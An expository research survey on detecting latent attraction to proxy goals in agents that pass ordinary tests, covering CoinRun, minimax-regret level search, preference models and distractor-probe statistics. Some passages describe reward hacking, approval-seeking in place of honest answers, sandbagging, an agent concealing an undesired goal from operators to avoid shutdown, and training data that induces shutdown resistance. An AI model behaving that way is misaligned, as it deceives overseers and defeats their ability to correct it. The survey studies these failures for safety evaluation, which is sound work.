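# Detecting latent attraction to a proxy goal in agents that currently behave well

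## What it means for a well-behaved agent to be drawn to a proxy

An artificial agent can behave well in every ordinary test and still be disposed to pursue a proxy, something that merely accompanied its intended goal during training. This disposition shows only when the proxy and the goal no longer occur together. Most research on the problem uses the term goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The first experiments, from 2022, mainly used agents in small video games and simulated worlds. Newer experiments also examine language models.

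An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and takes actions in them. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, which a neural network computes in current systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The reward is the number that carries this feedback, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The training distribution is the situations the agent meets during training and how often it meets each. A distribution shift is a change in that mix between training and later use, such as when an object turns up in a new place or a once-rare kind of request becomes common.

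The true goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses "proxy" to mean a goal that coincides with the true goal during training but not during deployment. A proxy may be a place, a colour, a companion, or the approval of whoever grades the work.

### The coin at the end of the level

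The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and no other reward. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" required the same moves.

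The researchers then put the coin in random accessible places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward was correct and came only from coins. "Run right" is a hypothesis about what the agent learned, though further experiments favoured it over "run to the wall". They also suggested that the part of the network that estimates value had learned a different proxy from the part that picks actions.

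An agent that runs right will collect many coins by accident, because they lie in its path. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how misleading the raw count can be. Its retrained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a script that only switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Some of the gap may exist because the trained agent survives longer and so passes more coins. In one recorded level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

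### Why an ordinary test cannot tell the two goals apart

A nominal test evaluates an agent in situations like those of training, where the true goal and the proxy require the same behaviour. If Langosco and colleagues had tested their agent only on new levels with the coin at the right-hand end, it would have passed, and testing it on a thousand more such levels would just have given a better estimate of its skill at running and jumping.

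Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the point exact. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to collect in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the same quantity under the proxy $\tilde R$. The level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

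that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true-goal score by more than a chosen margin $C$. In plain words, a distinguishing situation is one in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the true goal lead to different behaviour.

Under this definition, moving the coin does not always produce a distinguishing level. If the coin lies on the only path to the end of the level, a right-running agent must collect it, so the level can't separate that agent from one that seeks the coin. A distinguishing level also requires only that *some* proxy-seeking policy fails there. A particular agent with the wrong goal may still happen across the coin, so a single run is weak evidence of which goal an agent has.

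Training runs into the same obstacle as testing. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals when both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution used in training. They prove that if a training method might produce any agent that is fully capable on those distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges sharply from it elsewhere, then the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. The proof does not establish how likely this is. Which goal an agent acquires depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, and partly on the random initial weights. In practice, training often includes a few situations where the two goals require different behavior, and whether these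 correct the agent depends on how rare they are.

### Lost skill and wrong goal

An agent that misses the coin may be unable to reach it, and a tester has to rule this out before concluding anything about the agent's goals. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference between inability and pursuit of the wrong goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first, and in training it was often accompanied by an "expert" bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

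Both agents failed. The one with the flipped view had lost its skill, while the one with the anti-expert partner skillfully followed that partner through a world full of obstacles. The second agent also did more damage to its score, earning a large negative total when moving randomly or standing still would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues formalize this distinction by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. The first is that the agent was pursuing some goal. Averaging the path's probability over candidate goals gives $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$, where $\eta(R)$ is the prior weight on goal $R$. The second is that the agent was what they call a device, which follows a fixed rule from observation to action with no goal behind it. Averaging over such devices gives $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$. They define goal misgeneralization as low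 reward in the new environment together with $p_{\mathrm{agt}}>p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ on average. They tested the idea on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that headed straight for the goal's former location and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point.

The calculation needs a sensible prior over every goal an agent might have and, as they acknowledge, quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Shah and colleagues propose a more practical definition, which adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test situation. They provisionally count an agent as capable if a little tuning would make it do the task well. A control for this, called a capability check, might give a CoinRun agent a short round of extra training with coins in the middle of levels.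 If the agent quickly starts collecting them, it already had the necessary jumps and timing.

### A working definition of latent pull

A latent pull is a disposition, not visible in nominal tests, to pursue a proxy at the expense of the true goal. In measurable terms, an agent that passes its nominal tests and can reach the true goal in the test situation has a latent pull if it chooses the proxy there more often than it chooses a matched neutral object, or if it gives something up for the proxy. The neutral object should be as near, as large and as easy to see as the proxy, but without the proxy's history in training. Like the right-moving script in CoinRun, it shows how often the agent would end up at *any* such object.

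In simple environments, an agent's preferences are easy to measure by counting its choices. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures a preference as the proportion of runs in which the agent picks up one object before the other. In that study, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, run 100 mazes for every pair of objects and also record how often the agent reaches neither within 200 steps, which helps distinguish an agent that has stopped functioning from one that has no preference.

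The partner-following agent fits the second half of the definition because it gave up reward to stay with its partner. In all these cases, words such as "drawn" and "prefers" describe behaviour. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it.

When there are few runs, random error can look like a pull toward the proxy. A pull should lead the agent to the proxy more often than to the neutral object, while random errors should lead it to each about equally often.

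Reward hacking is more similar to latent attraction to a proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises it as doing well on a proxy reward and badly on the true one. The designers' measure was wrong, and anyone who inspects the work can see that the agent failed the task despite its high score. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores badly on its own training reward when the coin is moved. Seeking a grader's approval can be either kind of failure. It is reward hacking if the model learned to exploit mistakes the grader made in training. But Friedl and colleagues also prove that a model may learn to give the answers its evaluator would approve, instead of honest ones, even when the evaluator made no mistakes during training. Approval is then a proxy, like the right-hand wall in CoinRun, and the model's attraction to it stays latent until the evaluator errs.

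A latent pull toward a proxy also differs from deliberate concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines sandbagging as performing below a system's real capabilities on evaluations, potentially to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. Shah and colleagues describe a more worrying hypothetical system, which has an undesired goal, knows that its operators may shut it down for acting badly, and so behaves in training exactly as the intended system would. A latent pull requires no such knowledge. The CoinRun agent does not conceal its pull, which shows in its behaviour as soon as somebody moves the coin. An agent could also have a pull and conceal it, in which case a behavioural test works only if the agent does not recognise that it is being tested.

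### Why the pull is a matter of degree

The experiments seldom show an agent pursuing only the coin or only the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect the coin if it were invisible. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level collected it slightly more often than that, so the coin had a small influence on its behaviour. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the moved coin far more often, and more randomisation increased this further.

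Shah and colleagues saw an intermediate case in a grid game they call Monster Gridworld. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, and a shield destroys a monster on contact. They trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields after they had become useless. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it did not always put shields first.

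Brown and Young quantify such gradations by giving each object a score for a given agent. They model the probability that the agent picks A over B as $\sigma(\mathrm{score}(A)-\mathrm{score}(B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens. Scores fitted on some pairs of objects predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, so a single ranking with graded strengths describes these agents fairly well.

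An agent can be weakly drawn to a proxy and still reach its goal almost every time. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. One version of the grid contained a key but no door, so the key had no use. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Only 2.8% of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. A test that measured only success would have missed this. In another grid with two equally short routes, the model collected a key that lay on one of them 67.3% of the time. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs there, against 75.5% in an identical grid without the key, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate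 keys with progress in games, but this is a conjecture about its training, so the key is only a plausible proxy.

Because the pull comes in degrees, the tester has to choose a cut-off between "pull" and "no pull". The literature gives limited guidance on where to set it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but give no formal definition of low reward.

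### How to score a test, and the kinds of test there are

Two rates describe how well a test works at a given cut-off. The catch rate is how often the test flags agents that have a latent pull but pass nominal tests. The false-alarm rate is how often it flags agents without the pull. Both are needed because a test that flags every agent has a perfect catch rate. A stricter cut-off usually lowers both rates. To measure them, researchers need agents whose pull they already know about, which they usually get by deliberately training a hidden behaviour into a model. The chance that a new agent has a pull despite a clean result also depends on how common such pulls are.

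Tests for a latent pull fall into four families. Distractor probes present a suspected proxy and the true goal separately in an otherwise familiar setting. Off-distribution lures put the agent in an unfamiliar situation that may bring out the pull. Counterfactual edits change one feature of a situation and hold everything else fixed, so that the tester can attribute any change in behaviour to that feature. With a language model, the feature may be what the model believes its grader rewards. Internal readings measure the network's activity, often with an activation probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from that activity.

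## Deciding which proxies to test for

A distractor probe or a counterfactual edit can only test for a proxy that someone has already named, so the tester first lists the features that accompanied reward in training. For each feature, the tester estimates how easily the agent could have learned it and how often it diverged from the true goal. The tester then looks for situations where pursuing the feature would lead to different behavior than pursuing the true goal.

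### Features that accompanied the reward

Langosco and colleagues sort the proxies in their experiments into kinds, which make a reasonable checklist for agents that move around a simulated world. The proxy can be a direction, such as "right" in place of the coin. It can also be a location. They trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. The proxy can also be a single feature of the goal object. If several features identify the object, such as colour and shape, the agent needs to learn only one of them.

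A step on the way to the goal can become a proxy too. In the Keys and Chests game, researchers rewarded an agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned it no reward. The researchers separated the proxy from the goal by changing the ratio of keys to chests, without moving anything to an unusual place.

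Most tasks have far more possible proxies than a tester can examine. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal, either because they involve simpler features or because they turn up more often. They compare this with evolution, which selects for leaving many descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love.

### Ranking suspects by how easily a network learns them

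Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with a "core" feature that gave the right answer 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature whose reliability and strength in the input they could vary. When both features were equally reliable, the networks relied on the more available one. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input, the networks still relied on it more than a statistically ideal classifier would, and this excess reliance was greater in deeper networks. In a version with pictures, making an object larger was enough to increase a network's reliance on it.

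*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains part of this mathematically for simple linear networks. During training, the error along each feature shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $t$ is time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is larger for features shared by large clusters of training examples. The network therefore first learns a shortcut found in most examples. The shortcut also keeps a larger influence on the output after training.

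Both studies used classifiers, which don't pursue goals, so applying the results to agents requires extrapolation. Still, the results are a reason not to rule out a proxy just because it predicted reward slightly less reliably than the intended goal did. A large background feature present in nearly every episode belongs near the top of the list of proxies to test.

A ranking from one environment may not hold in another. In Langosco and colleagues' original version of the yellow-line experiment, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. In the mazes that Brown and Young built, agents usually preferred shape.

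### What earlier training leaves behind

Brown and Young studied how an agent's training history affects what it pursues later. Each of their mazes was an 8-by-8 grid containing one goal object, which was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent again, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 108 agents, including the original 12. They trained another 190 in mazes that sometimes also contained a second object that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

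Brown and Young then tested every agent on pairs of objects. Adding one new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects, and so 276 two-object test environments. They fitted the preference scores described earlier to each agent's choices on three quarters of the pairs and checked them on the rest, leaving out near-ties. Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between objects, so they might not have had an orderly ranking. Because they did, a tester can sample some of the pairs and infer most of the others.

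On average, the cross shape influenced the agents' later choices most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, influenced them least. A feature's influence also depended on the feature it was paired with. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

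Agents kept their first-stage preferences after second-stage training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage had rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. A list of proxies based only on the final stage of training would miss these earlier preferences.

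### Predicting a pull from training history

Brown and Young also built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It describes an object by a list $\phi$ of zeros and ones that records which features the object has. The value of the object to the agent is

$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot S w .$$

Here $w$ is a short list of numbers that training changes. The saliency matrix $S$ is the same for every agent. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature also changes the value of another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$.

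The model then simulates training by adjusting $w$ to make the goal object more likely to be reached. A term with weight $\tau$ keeps that probability from going all the way to 1, so the adjustment stops when the goal's value is $1/\tau$. If training runs until it stops, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi .$$

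Geometrically, training projects the old weights onto the set of weights that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$, moving them to the nearest point in that set. It changes them only as much as the current goal requires, so nothing in the update removes old preferences that don't interfere with that goal.

A small example with invented numbers shows the consequence. Let $S$ be diagonal, with entries of 1 for red and 2 for each shape, and let $1/\tau=5$. All weights start at zero. For a red diamond, $S^{T}\phi$ has entries of 1 for red and 2 for diamond, so its squared length is 5. The shortfall is also 5, so the multiplier is 1 and the weights become 1 and 2. Multiplying the weights by $S$ gives feature values of 1 for red and 4 for diamond.

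Suppose we now train the same agent on a red cross. This object is already worth 1 because it is red, so the shortfall is only 4 and the multiplier is 4/5. The value of red rises to 1.8 and the value of cross to 3.2, while diamond stays at 4.

| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of red diamond | Value of red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
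| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 |

The agent in the last row reaches a lone red cross more than 99% of the time, so it would pass a nominal test. But when the maze also contains a red diamond, the model predicts that the agent will choose the diamond in about 69% of the runs in which it reaches either object, since $\sigma(5.8-5)\approx0.69$. The model predicts this latent pull using only the agent's training history and the shared settings.

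The real model has 57 such settings, fitted to all 298 agents together. On the data Brown and Young used to fit it, it predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, and in 79.03% when they disregarded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Its average error barely rose on agents held out of the fitting, from 0.151 to 0.153, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 0 and uniform guessing scored 0.368. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse, at 0.204. A version given both stages but not their order scored 0.153 on the full data, almost as well as the complete model. For predicting these agents' preferences, the content of the training history therefore mattered much more than its order.

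Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may not hold for more complicated goals. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of random events in training. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this.

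That argument works better for averages than for any single agent. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes 512 agents trained to reach a white line, differing only in random seed. Exactly one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Evaluators can therefore use a forecast from training history to rank the proxies, but not to rule one out for a particular agent.

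### How often the proxy came apart from the goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about how many distinguishing levels in training are too few to correct an agent. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing by a margin $C$, and let $\beta$ be the same share in deployment. Suppose the remaining levels in both are non-distinguishing. Training seldom reaches the best possible average score, so let $\varepsilon$ be how far below that score it may stop.

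By the theorem, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy that training could accept is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true-goal score there. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that fails the true goal. It loses nothing in the other levels, because the best behaviour for the proxy in those levels is also best for the goal. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

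Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the best score. A pure proxy-seeker is then acceptable. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing with a margin of 0.5, the proxy-seeker will fall more than 0.45 short in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy can survive training, but doesn't give the probability that training will find one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The cheese usually lay in a corner in one game and on a dish in another, and the third game was a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner game and Keys and Chests kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

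The CoinRun result lies between these thresholds, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels already made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller share except zero, so the threshold in CoinRun could be lower. In their own cheese maze, the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

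These numbers don't provide a general cut-off. A feature that diverged from the goal in 5% of training episodes could be harmless in one environment and act as a proxy goal in another. It would be reasonable to keep testing for a suspected proxy unless it diverged from the goal in well over 10% of training episodes, and to be wary even then if the feature is highly available.

### Letting a search find the separating situations

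A tester doesn't always have to think of the separating situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, the gap between the best score possible in a level and the score the agent actually gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has near-zero regret when the cheese is there. Regret is also zero when walls completely surround the cheese, because no policy could reach it. Regret is high when the cheese is reachable but somewhere else. A search for high-regret levels will therefore find levels that distinguish going to the cheese from going to the corner, even if nobody has identified the corner as the proxy.

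The researchers ran this search during training, and the agent practised on the levels the search found. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true-goal score under any mix of the levels considered. Their simpler method stores levels, draws new ones from the training generator, estimates the regret of each and keeps those with the highest estimates. ACCEL, a more flexible method, also randomly edits the stored levels and checks whether the edited versions have high regret.

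In the corner game, every regret-based method produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that share. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

The researchers computed the best possible score in each maze exactly, using an algorithm that solves the maze, but this is impossible for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to use the highest score the agent has ever achieved in a level. This estimate was too low in Keys and Chests, where distinguishing levels have many keys and few chests and the agent seldom achieves a high score by luck. The regret therefore looked small, and the search passed over levels it should have kept. ACCEL with this estimate did worse in that environment than ordinary training on random levels.

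The search can also fail because it has no way to produce a distinguishing level. The simpler method can store only levels that the generator produces, so it won't find a distinguishing level if the generator always puts the cheese in the corner. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits moved walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, so they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure even though the generator produced none.

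The same search could find test situations for a finished agent. High regret may only mean that the agent lacks the skill for a level, so each level found needs a capability check before it counts as evidence that the agent is attracted to a proxy. The search also needs a reward signal that stays correct in strange situations, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. Such a signal is easy to provide when the goal is to reach cheese, but much harder when the reward is a grader's judgement, since the grader's approval may itself be the proxy.

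### Proxies nobody thought to list

Even in a simple maze, testers can give a proxy the wrong name. If an agent trained to reach a yellow line chooses a yellow gem over a red line, it looks like a preference for colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that many agents with this training also preferred a green line to the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape. This happened because the agents receive images as three separate grids for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. The results suggest that some agents had learned to find the line mainly by its brightness in the red grid and others by its brightness in the green grid, which testers would miss if they listed only "colour" and "shape" as possible proxies.

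Language models make the problem much larger, because their training data contains patterns that no one intended. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They attribute such failures to accidental correlations in training between the style of a prompt and the kind of response that followed it. Their tool SURF searches for more of these failures. One model writes prompts that combine features such as "asks for a yes or no answer", another scores how badly the tested model's replies break a written rule, and the search favours the features that appeared in the worst cases. In a search for unwarranted contradictions of the user, 52% of the final prompts for Haiku 4.5 produced one, against 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the prompts were selected to cause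 failures, these rates don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. SURF can find triggers that nobody suspected, but someone has to describe the bad behaviour first.

People who read training data unaided are not reliable at predicting its side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way, such as making it resist shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model. The pipeline selected for surprising effects, so people may do better on typical data, and the study was not limited to attraction to a proxy. Still, the gap between the researchers and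 the model is a good reason to have a strong model help human testers list the proxies to test for.

Other methods use a network's internal activity to forecast, before training, how it will behave. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports promising results with one of these methods, but mainly for open models, whose internals are accessible. The method also predicts only the combined effect of a whole dataset, so it can't identify the examples responsible. It is unknown how complete any list of proxies to test for could become. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how training a model to show one trait changes its other traits, but leaves open how well even an ideal predictor could forecast these changes.

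## Distractor probes that offer the proxy beside the goal

The most direct way to test a suspected proxy is to offer the agent a choice between the proxy and the true goal. In a distractor probe, the tester places the two apart and counts how often the agent goes to the proxy first. The count is easy to misread, since the agent may reach the proxy first only because it is on the way to the goal or because the agent tends to turn left.

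### Setting up a fair choice

In one of the maze games built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese usually lay on a dish. To test for attraction to the dish, a tester would generate new mazes like the training ones, but with the dish and the cheese in separate places, each the same number of steps from the mouse. The tester should run each maze twice, swapping the two objects the second time, so that a habit of turning left favours both equally. The tester should also exclude mazes in which the only path to one object crosses the other. Langosco and colleagues likewise left out runs in which their agent, offered a yellow gem and a red line, had to cross the line to reach the gem.

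The tester should also try many positions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed in one maze from their corner game and put the cheese in 122 places. Some agents reached the cheese for only some of the placements, so they could have passed or failed a single-placement test by luck. Language models may be less sensitive to layout. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed 300 grids, and swapped the start and the goal, without significantly changing GPT-OSS-20B's success rate or accuracy.

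The tester also needs to rerun the mazes with the matched neutral object from the working definition in place of the proxy. Size and visibility are easy to match, but novelty is harder. The agent has seen the dish throughout training, and it may approach or avoid another object just because the object is new. The best neutral object therefore appeared in training as often as the proxy, but in places unrelated to the reward.

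Some of Brown and Young's maze agents had already encountered a second object that gave no reward. Such an object is nearly neutral, though an agent may have learned that visiting it wastes time. If training included no suitable object, the tester can try several new ones and see whether the results agree. If the proxy is a location, such as one corner of a maze, another corner at the same distance can serve as the neutral alternative.

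The tester should fix the scoring rule before the first run. The rule should state what counts as reaching an object, how many steps the agent gets, how to count runs that reach neither object, and how large a difference between the proxy and the neutral object counts as a pull. Someone who settles these points after seeing the results can easily find a pull or explain one away. The tester should also record whether the agent eventually reached the goal, because an agent can visit the proxy first and still pass an ordinary test.

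### Separating distraction from confusion

A low count of proxy choices can simply mean that the agent is incompetent. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models that process images and text on 1,198 screenshots containing something irrelevant, such as a pop-up coupon. Each model had to choose the next action toward a user's goal. The researchers scored each action as serving the goal, following the distraction, or invalid, meaning it matched nothing available on the screen.

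The small model Qwen-VL-chat seemed fairly resistant to pop-ups because it could barely operate the screen. It followed the distraction only 15.94% of the time, but 83.76% of its actions were invalid. When the researchers listed the available actions in the prompt, invalid actions fell to 4.56% and distracted ones rose to 75.92%.

Confusion can also produce a false alarm. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, describe a run in which GPT-5-mini had to walk around a block of lava to reach a goal. The model miscounted its column, concluded that it was below the gap, and moved up into the lava. A tester who looked only at its final position might have mistaken this error for an attraction to lava.

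To check capability, the tester runs the same mazes with the goal in the same places but no distractor. If the agent often fails these runs, its behavior can't provide clear evidence about its preferences. The mazes may also cause failures. Some of the test mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated had no solution, so they used agents trained only on distinguishing levels to show how high a score was realistic.

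### Reading the counts

Suppose an agent reaches the proxy first in 12 of 100 mazes and the neutral object first in 3 of another 100. These numbers are invented. The difference is 9 percentage points, and the usual approximate 95% interval for it is

$$0.12-0.03\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{100}+\frac{0.03\times0.97}{100}}\;=\;0.09\pm0.072,$$

or about 2 to 16 points. The approximation is rough when one count is as small as 3. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, gives 1.6 to 17.1 points.

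Both intervals exclude zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the mazes were well balanced and the agent passed its capability check, the result is reasonable evidence that the agent has a preference for this proxy. The size of the preference is very uncertain, since the data fit both a barely measurable effect and one that changes a sixth of all runs. The result also doesn't show how often the agent will go to the proxy in deployment, where the two objects may be at different distances. Nor does it show whether another agent with the same training would have the same preference.

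The evidence is weaker if the tester tried many proxies and reported the best result. With ten harmless proxies and independent tests, the chance that at least one interval would lie entirely above zero is roughly 22%. Retesting the one suspicious proxy on a fresh set of mazes would solve this problem.

Using the same 100 mazes for both objects can make a difference between them easier to detect. Suppose the agent went to the proxy in 12 mazes and to the neutral object in 3. If it also went to the proxy in those 3 mazes, nine mazes favour the proxy and none favours the neutral object. A fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about 0.4% of the time. If the two sets of mazes don't overlap, the split is 12 to 3 and the probability is 3.5%.

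Small pulls take many more runs to detect. To catch a rise from 3% to 6% four times out of five, a tester would need about 750 mazes of each kind. It often takes less work to change the mazes so that the same pull produces a larger effect.

### Putting a price on the proxy

An agent that values the goal much more than the proxy will nearly always choose the goal when both are equally far away. Cost titration means varying how far the agent must go for each object until its choice changes. Let $x$ be the extra distance to the proxy, that is, the number of steps to the proxy minus the number of steps to the goal. A simple model of the choice is

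$$P(\text{proxy})=\sigma\left(v_{\text{proxy}}-v_{\text{goal}}-kx\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the two $v$ terms are the values that the agent's choices imply, and $k$ is how much each extra step reduces an object's appeal. This adds a price for distance to the pairwise preference scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents. The tester runs mazes at several values of $x$ and fits the curve by logistic regression. The agent is equally likely to choose either object at the indifference point,

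$$x^{*}=\frac{v_{\text{proxy}}-v_{\text{goal}}}{k}.$$

When $x^{*}$ is negative, the proxy must be $|x^{*}|$ steps closer than the goal for the agent to choose the proxy half the time.

In the following invented example, $k=0.5$, the proxy is worth 4 less than the goal, and the neutral object is worth 8 less.

| Position of the object relative to the goal | Agent chooses the proxy | Agent chooses the neutral object |
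|---|---|---|
| Same distance | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 steps closer | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 8 steps closer | 50% | 1.8% |
| 12 steps closer | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 16 steps closer | 98.2% | 50% |

When the proxy and the goal are equally far away, this agent almost always chooses the goal. A tester who ran 20 such mazes would have about a 70% chance of never seeing it choose the proxy. When the proxy is eight steps closer than the goal, the agent chooses the proxy half the time, but it would choose a neutral object in the same place less than 2% of the time.

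The neutral object needs its own curve, because an agent may pick up almost anything that is close enough. Here the agent is indifferent between the goal and the proxy when the proxy is 8 steps closer, and between the goal and the neutral object when that object is 16 steps closer. The 8-step difference measures how much more the proxy attracts this agent than an object without the proxy's history.

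The model assumes that every step carries the same penalty, which may not be true near walls or hazards. If the agent doesn't choose the proxy at any distance tested, the data only bound the indifference point.

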